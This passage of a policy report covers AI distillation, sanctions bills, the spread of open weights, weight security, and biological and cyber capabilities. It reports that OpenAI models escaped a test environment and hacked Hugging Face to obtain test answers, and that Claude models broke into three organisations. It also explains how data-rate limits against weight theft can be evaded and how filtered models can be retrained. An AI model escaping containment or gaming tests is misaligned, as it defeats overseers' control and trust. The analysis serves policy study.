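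Withholding a model doesn't keep its capabilities unique for long either. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. According to the House committee, an American developer found five months later that an open model from Z.ai could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level. Z.ai reached that level without general access to Mythos Preview, though distillation may have helped, since the agencies say that by then it had distilled billions of tokens from other American models.

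### What would sanctions and H.R. 8283 change?

Distillation is not a crime in itself. It usually breaks a company's terms of use, and using fake accounts to do it may amount to fraud, but an American lawsuit is unlikely to deter a developer in Beijing. Export controls do not clearly apply either. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration, said in Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to some technology that foreigners use through the cloud, was in committee at the time.

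In an April 2026 memo, the White House committed to sharing information with companies and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren doubted that this would frighten Chinese developers (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. Just Security sets out how it would work:

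- Within 180 days, the government would identify who had extracted capabilities from closed American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would report to Congress and update its findings each year for three years.
- It would publish a list of the attackers.
- A committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.
- The president could freeze their property, but would not have to.

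The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* lists passage by the full House as pending. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. According to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), a separate bill from October would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on defending against distillation.

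The administration could already impose most of these penalties, but Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a security risk. Adding a company to the Entity List may also achieve little on its own. Z.ai has been listed since January 2025, yet the agencies accuse it of distilling American models on a large scale until the middle of 2026. Freezing a company's property and cutting it off from American payments and cloud services would hurt it more.

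It would also hurt Americans. Just Security expects cloud providers to face heavy screening duties, and firms that build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, to face hard questions. According to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics say the bill defines extraction too broadly and relies on terms of service, which companies write and can change at any time. They want to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and protect open-source work and safety research. These changes would keep penalties aimed at the harmful conduct, and the errors in the September advisory are a good reason to publish the evidence.

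The investigation may be the most useful part of the bill. Officials would examine how each company works and could find out how much its models depend on distillation, which neither side of the debate knows.

Sanctions on named companies affect only the developers who query American models directly. Just Security cites an analysis of how other Chinese developers then gain the same capabilities from published methods and open models. Moonshot released K3's weights, so a follower can run the model on its own chips and read its full reasoning and the probability of every token. It can then distil from K3 without needing an account that someone could close.

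## What is left to control once model weights spread?

Anyone who downloads a model like Kimi K3 gets the result of its training without paying for it. The main remaining physical limit is the hardware needed to run the model, which is tiny compared with the hardware used to train it.

### Running a model and training one

At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1.13 TB, enough for the model and the text it is working on. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, the server's eight chips would need almost a thousand years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but they can run the finished model as soon as they have the weights.

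The largest open models no longer fit on a single server. According to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 TB, which three H200 servers could hold. Renting the servers' 24 chips at $3 per chip-hour would cost $72 an hour. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the requirement to two servers. Smaller models can fit on a consumer graphics card, and in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, such models were matching frontier performance a year or less after frontier models reached it.

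Training compute helps to predict which models a group can build, but not which it can use, because the group can download models that others trained. A group with a few dozen chips will nearly always get further with a downloaded model than with one it trains from scratch.

### Release, leak and theft

Most weights spread because the developer publishes them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than three million, and developers have made over 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use, ban customers or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

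Weights can also leak when somebody with permission to use them passes them on. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then thousands of people could have had one. In March a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600, showing how cheaply a recipient could adapt such a model. That July Meta itself published the next generation, Llama 2.

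In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral also leaked, appearing on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral had built that model by retraining Llama 2, which had been openly released.

Better defences against hackers would not have stopped a customer's employee from leaking the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by giving out fewer copies, or by letting customers use the model only through its own servers. If weights have reached only a small group, authorities might still step in before they spread further, but Barnett doubts that anyone could verify that no other copies existed.

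Theft is harder to study, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may never notice. Two cases that did become public involved secrets other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres. Stealing weights would give a thief much more than either, because it would save them the training as well as the research.

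### How long until an equally good model is free to download?

A closed model's capabilities stay exclusive only until someone releases the weights of an equally good one. Epoch AI estimates how long this takes by finding the best open-weight model available on each day, then the last date on which the best model overall, open or closed, was not clearly better than it.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5's score of 150 was the record until Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But the Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scores are both uncertain, and their ranges overlap. Epoch AI's main test counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulations. On that test, open models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026, compared with six months if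 the open model's score had to be higher outright.

The lag between open and closed models may be even longer than six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison.

Open models were usually further behind in cyber capabilities. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few such simulations. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight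 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3, using a version of the ECI built from cyber tests.

The most recent general estimates of the lag are shorter. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months on an overall ranking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

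| Source | What it measures | Period | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability (ECI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability (ECI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hugging Face | General capability | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
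| AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A government that protects only the weights of closed frontier models should expect most of their capabilities to become freely available within two to seven months of release. Keeping a model private for three months before release might extend that to ten months after training, but developers trying to catch up without using its outputs will keep working in the meantime.

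The lag also depends on which companies keep publishing weights, and Epoch AI notes that they often change their minds. Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, has backed away from them, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu started publishing weights after DeepSeek released R1. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A small group needs only one strong developer to publish, so a rule that binds American companies would not stop the group from downloading Chinese models.

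### How well do developers guard their weights?

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). It has five levels, each defined by the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A skilled professional working alone | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
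| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery. It advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access, and limit what software can do with the weights. It thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of research and help from governments.

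Developers have mostly described which attackers they aim to stop, rather than shown that they can stop them. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard that covered criminal groups and most other attackers, but not leading states or sophisticated insiders. This fell slightly short of RAND's level 3, which includes insiders. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

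One of the more promising defences against weight theft is a limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic included in its 2025 standard. It relies on weights being far larger than ordinary answers. Suppose an eight-chip server writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers, which is 40 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. If the server could send no more than this, a thief would need about 290 days to copy 1 TB of weights.

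The limit is weaker at a large data centre, where a thief could copy a different piece of the model from each of a thousand servers and finish in seven hours. The company therefore also has to check where the data goes and whether it looks like text. Thieves can also shrink the weights first, for which Barnett cites *Aggressive compression enables LLM weight theft* (Brown et al., 2026). Making the file ten times smaller would cut the 290 days to 29.

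A data limit also fails if the network has an unknown exit. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. The models were on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April, from environments it had believed were sealed. These incidents were not weight thefts, but a thief could use the same kind of gap, which the companies were slow to notice.

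On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for laws requiring developers to assess and test their models for risk. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the delay is mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (getting the model to behave as intended), and that no incident prompted it. Anthropic had decided that its next models needed a higher standard of security than it had, and in saying so it described its position more frankly than a leading developer does by publishing a target.

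Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. Deutscher also reports that OpenAI has announced a delay like Anthropic's for its next flagship model. Amodei wants auditors to run simulated cyberattacks on developers, which would test how well they protect their weights more directly than relying on a company's description of its defences.

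Open releases limit what a thief can gain. If an equally good model will be free in four months, stealing one gives the thief only a four-month head start, which may not justify a billion-dollar operation. Thieves gain more when a developer has a much better unreleased model, and companies are most likely to hold back the models they consider most dangerous. Security therefore matters most for unreleased models, from the first weeks of training onwards.

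### Does restraint have to come before training?

Barnett argues that governments have to stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it, because a country that later deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to a rival. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and developers save more copies along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. This would be easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer controls the building.

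The only control left would be over who runs the model. Inspectors would have to find every cluster large enough to run it, including ones with a few dozen chips, and check what each was doing. Barnett considers this far harder than watching the few sites that can train a frontier model, so his proposed international agreement caps training compute but lets people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous.

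The plan's weak point is that, as Barnett accepts, nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training it. A limit low enough to be safe would also block many harmless and useful models. Barnett also sets a demanding standard of proof, because he has in mind rival states that do not trust each other. A government dealing with one company on its own territory might accept less certainty, and inspectors would still reduce the danger by confirming that the company had deleted its known copies.

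Barnett's argument is also weaker where the harm depends on running a model at large scale. AISI's simulated network attack allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Using all of them would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, which has 49 billion active parameters. Sixteen H200s, enough to hold the model, could do that in about half an hour at the rate used above, or a few hours if they ran less efficiently. Ten thousand such runs a day would need about 2,800 chips even at the faster rate.

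Chip controls and cloud monitoring could therefore make a mass campaign harder but would hardly affect a single attack. AISI estimates that a run costs $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. Automating AI research would probably need many copies working continuously, which governments would have a better chance of noticing. Barnett says a model may also need a large cluster that a government already monitors if it becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference compute for long reasoning. To keep chips in such clusters, he suggests restricting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead.

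None of this helps much with a model that can give one person dangerous assistance in a few conversations. Barnett is right that the last good opportunity to control such a model comes before its weights leave the developer, and possibly before training.

### The arguments over open release

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 turned this into a public dispute in the United States. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. More than 50 companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

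The letter's economic case is that open models give more businesses access to AI and more suppliers to choose from. Prices support this. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, at $50, in a web-design comparison. Users can also run an open model privately, and AISI notes that no supplier can change or discontinue an open model they depend on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

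Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

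In October, Epoch AI reported an example that supports Papadatos. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can ship its fixes faster, but many organisations take months to install an update. Defenders are even worse off in biology. The Center for AI Safety points out that many people would die before AI could help produce a vaccine.

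The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. The letter does not ask for every model to be open, and it describes a role for specialised, inexpensive models alongside frontier ones. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than the United States has, and such a government could keep its best model secret. Banning American companies from using Chinese weights would not prevent that or stop criminals from downloading the weights, so the ban would mainly affect law-abiding firms.

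The disagreement is about a small number of highly capable models. For cyber risks, delaying the release of their weights may be a reasonable compromise. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. A developer could extend that time by waiting several months before publishing its weights, but this works only if every developer with a similarly capable model also waits. Waiting would help less against biological misuse, where there may be no quick fix to prepare.

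## Do biological and cyber capabilities depend on the same inputs?

Most of the evidence on what compute, data and post-training contribute comes from tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It may not carry over to the capabilities that worry governments. Some of the models that concern biosecurity experts are not language models, and cyber capability depends a lot on the tools and search procedures that people build around a model.

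### Chatbots and protein models

General language models matter in biology because they can explain, plan and troubleshoot. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks the most immediate risk is that these models and open biological tools make misuse easier. The knowledge involved probably depends on much the same inputs as other academic knowledge. Pre-training compute sets a fairly reliable ceiling on scores on GPQA, a science test that includes biology, though written questions are a poor measure of practical laboratory skill.

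Specialised biological models learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. ESM-2, a family of protein language models, learned by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Such a model can estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, which helps researchers design drugs and vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need different policies.

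A novice would struggle to use a protein model, because it produces scores and sequences rather than advice. General models are lowering that barrier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI agents can now operate biological tools and laboratory equipment for a user who gives instructions in plain language. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore focuses on the risks of combining agents with these tools. A specialised model that needs little compute may become much easier to misuse once a general model trained with a great deal of compute can run it.

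### How many biological tools are there, and how much compute do they need?

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed AI-enabled biological tools for their Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports 1,131 tools from 76 countries, in eight categories that range from protein engineering to vaccine design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the total as 1,107. The team scored 57 of the most advanced tools on their potential for misuse, their maturity and how easily people can get them.

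RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that they need individual follow-up. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that 82.5% of the 57 had at least one open-source component. It also notes that 61.5% of the most dangerous group were fully open, but this is eight tools out of 13, so a different judgement about one tool would change the figure by almost eight percentage points. The 57 were also selected as leading tools, not sampled at random. Still, safeguards seem to be rare across the field. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the larger report, says that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any.

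Zakaria writes that many of these tools need "modest" compute and often escape hardware controls. Published model sizes allow a rougher but more concrete estimate. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained their own versions of ESM-2. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists the sizes of Evo and Evo 2, which learn from DNA. The 6ND rule gives the last column.

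| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, largest retrained version | 3 billion | 315 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Evo | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Evo 2, if trained once on its whole dataset | 7 billion | 8.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3, for comparison | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

The largest ESM-2 model would take about 4,700 H100-hours and about $19,000 to train, at the chip efficiency and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A cluster of 64 H100s could train it in three days. Export controls that leave a country with a hundred thousand chips cannot prevent such a training run. A compute threshold designed for general models would not cover it, though legislators can set a lower one for biological models.

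Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that regulators should look mainly at a model's training data and intended use. They accept compute as a rough proxy for capability in a few cases, including models for designing synthetic biology, but these estimates suggest that a general threshold works badly for those models. Compute does matter within a single family of models. When Maiwald and colleagues enlarged ESM-2 from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved considerably. The larger version required 375 times as much compute, but still took little compute to train.

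### Why data becomes a lever again

Developers of general models can stretch their text by repeating or rewriting it, and public text is too widely copied for anyone to withhold. But a developer can't learn how thousands of untested protein variants behave by rewriting existing data, because somebody has to make the variants and measure them in a laboratory. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* names the scarcity of this "functional" data as a current barrier to more capable models, whereas plain sequences are plentiful.

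*From capability uplift to capability governance* reports that the US National Academies treat data availability as a leading indicator of future biological AI capabilities. The laboratories that produce the most sensitive measurements are easier to identify than the people who might later download the data. This advantage could shrink as automation makes experiments cheaper, since researchers can already pay to use robotic "cloud labs" remotely.

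A developer can apply this lever by leaving hazardous data out of training, or the holder of the data can apply it by controlling who gets it.

### Filtering what a language model reads

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the first approach on general language models. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a specialist list, which were fewer than 10% of the total. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and removed those it classified as hazardous. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

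"Deep Ignorance" compares several models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by a keyword blocklist, about 8% of pre-training documents, without using a classifier to review them first.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, while guessing among four options should score about 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version in which a model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

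Filtering was also harder to undo than the alternatives. Anyone with a model's weights can usually undo safety training with a few hundred more training steps. The filtered models still did poorly after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the other methods withstood.

That is a large relative improvement, but undoing it still costs little. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same experiment less favourably. They take it to show that roughly 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and they estimate that one such run costs about $50. They add that anyone attempting this would need a suitable dataset and some skill in machine learning. For an amateur, those may be greater obstacles than the $50.

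The models could also use information they had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore regain part of the ability, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could read the same documents without its help. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, reduced this problem. No combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together.

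The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model for everybody and give vetted researchers a version connected to a database of the withheld material.

The test measures factual recall, which is only part of what a novice would need. The experiment also does not show that filtering works as well on frontier models, which have many times more parameters and can infer more from the data that remains.

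### Do biological models stay ignorant?

The main safeguard developers of biological models have used is leaving data out of training. The open version of ESM3, a successor to ESM-2, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both models did badly on the excluded material, as their developers intended.

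Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well Evo 2's exclusion of viral data lasts. They compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 0 means no relation and 1 perfect agreement. Further training on viral data, which took about 29 H100-hours, raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This closed most of the gap with models trained without any exclusion, but 0.164 is still a weak correlation, so the recovered ability was limited. Wei and colleagues also found useful signals inside the model before any further training.

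Narrow exclusions worked worst. When the data left out a species but included its close relatives, the model soon learned to handle the missing species too. Learning carried over much less between more distant groups, so a developer that relies on exclusion has to exclude broadly.

Wei and colleagues had no copy of Evo 2 trained on the full data, so they could not measure exactly how much the exclusion had reduced its performance. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by training pairs of ESM-2 models, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes. Filtering mattered more as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations (with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some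 others showed hardly any, so an average can hide large gaps in protection.

Further training on the removed proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and took less than half a per cent of the compute used to train it. Larger models cost more to restore. Even if the cost rose with the square of the number of parameters, much faster than it did in these experiments, restoring a model ten times larger would cost only about $8,000.

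Filtering is worth doing because it requires few resources and leaves other abilities almost intact, but it protects an open model only while the missing data is hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues restored the filtered abilities in their models with sequences from a public database.

### Grading access to pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on pathogen data, which it sorts into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to what an AI model could learn from it.

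| Level | Data covered, in brief | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
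| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, sending their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Only checked results could leave. If scientists trained a model on the most hazardous material, they could not take its weights out of the environment. Health researchers in England and Wales already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

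Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded scientists, who would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. A related proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would grade access to the tools in a similar way.

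More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on such data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the idea to protecting health records. But *Responsible AI in biotechnology* describes experts who fear that restrictions would slow science and international cooperation, and notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for responding to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the same concern about the first weeks of a pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions for a significant, ongoing outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first, and the earliest data may be the most urgent.

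A more basic limit is that the rules would apply only to new data. They could not have stopped Maiwald and colleagues' cheap recovery, which used sequences that anyone can already download. The case for the proposal therefore depends on whether future laboratory measurements will add much that existing sequences can't supply. Bloomfield and colleagues assume they will, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a body. They concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach generalised.

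Countries would also have to act together, since a dataset restricted in one country is still public if another publishes it. Even so, the proposal affects only a small share of biological data and gives governments a way to act before a model exists, which few other levers on biological tools do.

### What do cyber scores depend on?

Cybersecurity has no equivalent of scarce laboratory data. Source code, security fixes and reports of past flaws are public, largely because defenders need them. A developer that filtered them out of its training data would also make its model worse at ordinary programming. Models can also learn by practising, because a program that attacks a test system either works or fails, and a computer can grade each attempt. This makes cybersecurity well suited to reinforcement learning (RL), as mathematics and coding are.

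General scores predict cyber ability only loosely. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, came close to the leading American model on the ECI but did much worse in a simulated network attack, so size was evidently not enough. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by more on a long simulation than on short tasks. One plausible reason is that leading companies have given their models more practice at long tasks, which requires RL compute and good environments. But these tests compare finished models, and closed developers don't disclose model sizes or RL budgets, so the results can't separate the effects of size, post-training and general skill.

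More inference compute lets a model work longer on one attack or lets a user run it many times. *Needles and haystacks*, from the code-scanning company Semgrep, points out that running an open model ten times can still make financial sense if each run costs a tenth as much. However, repeated runs help only if there is a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones and the problem is within the model's ability.

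### Could small open models match Mythos?

Whether the model or the surrounding system matters more became a public dispute in April 2026. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The company limited access to a group of organisations that would use the model to find and fix such flaws. If small open models could also find them, withholding Mythos would achieve little.

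Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of the ability was already widely available. He founded AISLE, whose system for finding flaws uses models from several developers, so he has a commercial interest in the view that the system matters more than the model. His team tested eight models, most of them small or open, on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Each model received the faulty function on its own, with an explanation of the function's role and in some cases a hint about what to consider, and answered once without tools. Semgrep later tried a harder version, asking five models to find the vulnerability in a whole file.

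| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort: flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system | The faulty function and context | All eight models found it |
| Fort: the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | The faulty function and context | One of eight explained it fully |
| Fort: FreeBSD after the repair | The repaired function | 12 of 18 runs wrongly reported a flaw |
| Semgrep: the OpenBSD flaw | The whole file | No model gave a completely correct answer |

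The smallest model that found the FreeBSD flaw uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. This is good evidence that recognising a fairly simple flaw no longer needs a frontier model once someone has pointed to the right function. The OpenBSD result is weaker evidence. The one model that succeeded was also small, with 5.1 billion active parameters, but the other seven did not fully explain the flaw, and one labelled the code safe.

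Finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program is a different task, because almost all of the code is sound. If a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5% of sound functions would produce about 500 false alarms. The error rate in Fort's test of repaired code was two-thirds, although code that closely resembles a known flaw is probably harder to judge than ordinary code. Fort accepts that small models need a surrounding system to choose where they look and check what they report.

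*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* criticises the comparison because the small models started with much of the search already done. In a published exchange with Fort, its author cites Semgrep's experiment as closer to the conditions Mythos faced. But Semgrep's test does not separate large models from small ones well, since Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed it too. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, identifying the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding only once.

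Results also varied with the set-up. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on flaws that developers had already fixed. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Vidoc concluded that the building blocks were publicly available, but making them work reliably was still the hard part.

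As Fort acknowledges, none of these tests shows that a small model could have found the flaws unaided or turned them into working attacks. The models he tested described possible ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none produced the method Mythos had used, and his team did not check whether the alternatives worked.

Part of the argument is now obsolete because open models have improved. Within five months, one from Z.ai could build exploits at a comparable level. Withholding Mythos therefore probably gave defenders some extra months for the hardest tasks and very little extra time for the simple ones.

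### Which input matters most in each domain?

| Capability | Main limiting input | What can a government restrict? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological advice from general models | Pre-training compute and relevant text | Large training runs; developers can also filter text | Moderate for knowledge, weak for laboratory work |
| Prediction and design with biological models | Relevant data, especially laboratory measurements | New hazardous data, but not published data | Good for sequences, weak for laboratory measurements |
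| Recognising a flaw in selected code | Little beyond a small open model | Almost nothing | Moderate: many models but few flaws |
| Finding and exploiting flaws unaided | A strong model, post-training and inference compute | Access to the best models, for some months | Weak on the share of each input |

The evidence on biological sequences is the best of these because Maiwald and colleagues changed one input and kept the rest the same. A comparable cyber experiment would start from one base model, vary the amount of RL and the number of tokens separately, and test every version on whole programs without hints. A developer or a government institute could run it and publish the overall scores while keeping the details private.

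## Where do current laws set their triggers, and do they catch the right developers?

Most laws on advanced AI determine which developers they cover by setting a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

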